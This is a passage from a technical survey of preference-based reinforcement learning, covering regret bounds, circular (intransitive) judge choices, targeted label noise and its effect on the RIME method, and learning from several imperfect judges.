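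In a process with a fixed horizon, the score regret is also unchanged, because the expected shortfall of a policy's trajectories equals the gap between its value and the best value. In the running example, a policy that takes "risky" with probability p has expected shortfall 0.1(1 − p), and its value, 0.3 + 0.1p, is below the best value, 0.4, by the same amount. A bound on score regret for summed step rewards therefore still applies, provided that the learner's class of rewards contains the advantages and its bounds allow for their size. The class contains them when there are finitely many states and a separate reward for each step, but it may not in a linear Markov decision process, because the maximum in V need not be linear in the features.

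The drawback is that the learner does not learn the reward itself. The comparisons show that "risky" is 0.1 better than "safe", but not how far apart G, M and B are, so the learner needs new answers if the transition probabilities change.

Estimation errors are more dangerous when episodes can vary in length, because the constant that comparisons leave undetermined then matters. If that constant makes the learned advantage +0.05 around a loop, an agent that can continue indefinitely gains more by circling than by finishing. Knox et al. find that using the advantage as a reward changes behaviour only if the largest learned advantage in some state is not 0, and that the damage depends on the rewards available around such loops. They recommend skipping the planning step and taking the action with the highest learned advantage. Christiano et al. avoided the problem by removing variable-length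 episodes, although they did so because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task.

### Circular choices

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic evidence that people's choices can be circular. He offered students gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some students tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between the two extremes, where the difference in probability was easy to notice. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed likely to behave this way. Iverson and Falmagne argued in 1985 that his statistical test was flawed and that chance could explain most of the circular choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober found that new data were largely consistent with people switching between several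 transitive rankings.

Instructions to judges can produce the same pattern. Christiano et al. told contractors to prefer the clip in which a hopping robot moved further to the right and, if the two were "roughly tied", the clip in which it was higher. Suppose the robot moves 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 metres in clips X, Y and Z, is lowest in X and highest in Z, and a contractor treats differences below 0.15 metres as ties. The contractor then prefers Y to X and Z to Y because of height, but X to Z because of distance. If a learner sees these three answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three clips the same score and predicts that each clip in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred.

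A hidden reward still can't explain the cycle if the judge is switching between rankings. A judge who switches evenly between the three rankings from the earlier car journey example produces the same cycle, with each preference holding two thirds of the time. A group of people whose rankings differ but are each consistent can produce the same result.

Guarantees about return or score are meaningless for a judge whose choices are circular, and the proofs for PPS and PEPS no longer apply because they need transitivity. A von Neumann winner still exists, and PbOP's bound on preference regret still holds if the learner's function class contains the judge's probabilities. PbOP also needs those probabilities to stay the same over time, so its bound does not cover a judge whose mix of rankings drifts. It is unclear how often circular choices matter in practice. The hopping robot learned to hop despite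 its instructions, perhaps because few of the compared clips were close enough to count as ties.

### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

If a judge's answer is reversed with the same probability e for every pair, the probability that the answer favors τ₁ becomes e + (1 − 2e) · σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)). This is still a valid link when e is below ½. If the learner knows e, the guarantees for known links still hold, with κ multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 5 when e = 0.4.

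Errors that affect only some pairs can do more harm than errors that affect all pairs, even when there are fewer of them. Take the running example at β = 1. If 30% of all answers are reversed and the learner ignores this, it estimates that G is 0.27 above M and M is 0.12 above B. The estimated advantage of "risky" is then 0.4 · 0.27 − 0.6 · 0.12 = 0.04, so the learner still correctly chooses "risky". If instead 30% of the answers about G and M are reversed and the rest are left alone, the estimated difference between M and B stays at 0.3. The estimated advantage of "risky" falls to −0.07, and the learner wrongly chooses "safe", even if it gets more answers of the same kind.

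Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such errors on simulated robots. A program compared true returns, and the experimenters then reversed 10% to 40% of its answers. In the uniform condition they chose these answers at random. In the others they targeted particular pairs:

- pairs with a large difference in the size of the robot's joint torques;
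- pairs of similar trajectories, measured either directly or after a neural network had compressed them;
- pairs with nearly equal returns according to the learner's current reward model;
- pairs chosen by a mixture of these criteria.

The main method tested was RIME, which filters out answers that disagree strongly with its current predictions and reverses some of them. The table gives RIME's average final return over five runs on two of the robots.

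| Which answers were reversed | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 30% | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 473 | 848 | 363 |
| Large torque differences | 642 | 440 | 905 | 625 |
| Similar trajectories | 585 | 381 | 777 | 517 |
| Nearly equal predicted returns | 550 | 182 | 918 | 498 |
| Similar trajectories and nearly equal predictions | 562 | 295 | 762 | 369 |

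On HalfCheetah, every kind of targeted error did more damage than random errors at these rates. At 40%, the return was 309 with random errors, 2 when the errors fell on pairs with nearly equal predictions, and practically 0 with the mixture in the last row. RIME handles errors on nearly equal pairs poorly because a wrong answer about a pair it rates as even does not contradict its prediction. On Walker, though, several kinds of targeted error did less damage than random errors. Across three robots and four error rates, targeted errors gave a lower average return in 65 of 96 comparisons. The spread between runs was often more than 100 points, so many individual differences could be due to chance.

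RIME's filtering did not reliably help. Li and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and the exploration method RUNE, none of which is designed to detect errors. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah tests, 37% of the Walker tests and 44% of the tests on a four-legged robot. SURF often did worst, possibly because its artificial answers repeat the judge's mistakes.

The same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. In one test, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong answer does little harm. Nobody has established which of these patterns human errors follow, and Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

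### Several imperfect judges

Using more judges averages out their random errors but not the errors they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much a learner can gain. In each episode, the learner runs a policy of its choice and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each say which run they prefer. The sources can be people, reward models or simple rules. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's run in episode k with probability pₖ, but source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The total deviation of each source has a limit ω:

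Σ |pₖᵐ − pₖ| ≤ ω, summed over the K episodes.

The deviations may depend on the trajectories and on all earlier events, so this model can include targeted errors. Shi and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least max(√(K/M), ω).

The first term is the regret caused by randomness in the answers, and it falls as M grows. An example explains the second. Suppose one of two actions should beat the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, but every source answers every comparison by tossing a fair coin. This stays within the budget, and the learner can't tell which action is better. It picks the wrong one about half the time, so its expected regret is about ω/2, even with a million sources.

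The RL-MSIP algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which its plausible reward models differ widely, so a biased answer cannot change the estimate much. For scores with d features and known transitions, its regret is of order d√(K/M) + dω. An optimistic learner that gives all answers equal weight can have regret of order ω√K, capped at K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, and leaving out constants and d, these expressions are 60 and 1,000. The earlier regret bounds for a single consistent judge therefore no longer hold unless the algorithm allows for the deviations.

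If the transitions are unknown, the bound has a larger multiple of ω and an extra term of order H√(d_P³K), where d_P is the number of transition features. The extra term does not shrink as M grows, because more opinions about the same run give no more information about the transitions. The abstract's bound of √(K/M) + ω omits this term.

The budget is strict. With K = 10,000 and M = 4, the two terms in the lower bound are equal at ω = 50, an average deviation of 0.005 per episode. In the example with reversed answers about G and M, each such comparison deviates by 0.10, so 10,000 of them bring ω to about 1,000. Any bias that persists at a constant rate makes ω grow in proportion to K, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. The guarantee suits judges whose errors become rare, such as annotators who improve with training, better than judges with a lasting difference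 of opinion.

The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If this limit is too low, the theorem gives only the trivial bound K.

Even with perfect sources, this regret measures how much less often the learner's runs beat the reference than the best policy's runs would, not how much return the learner loses. As with the preference regret described earlier, a learner with zero regret may still lose return in every episode.
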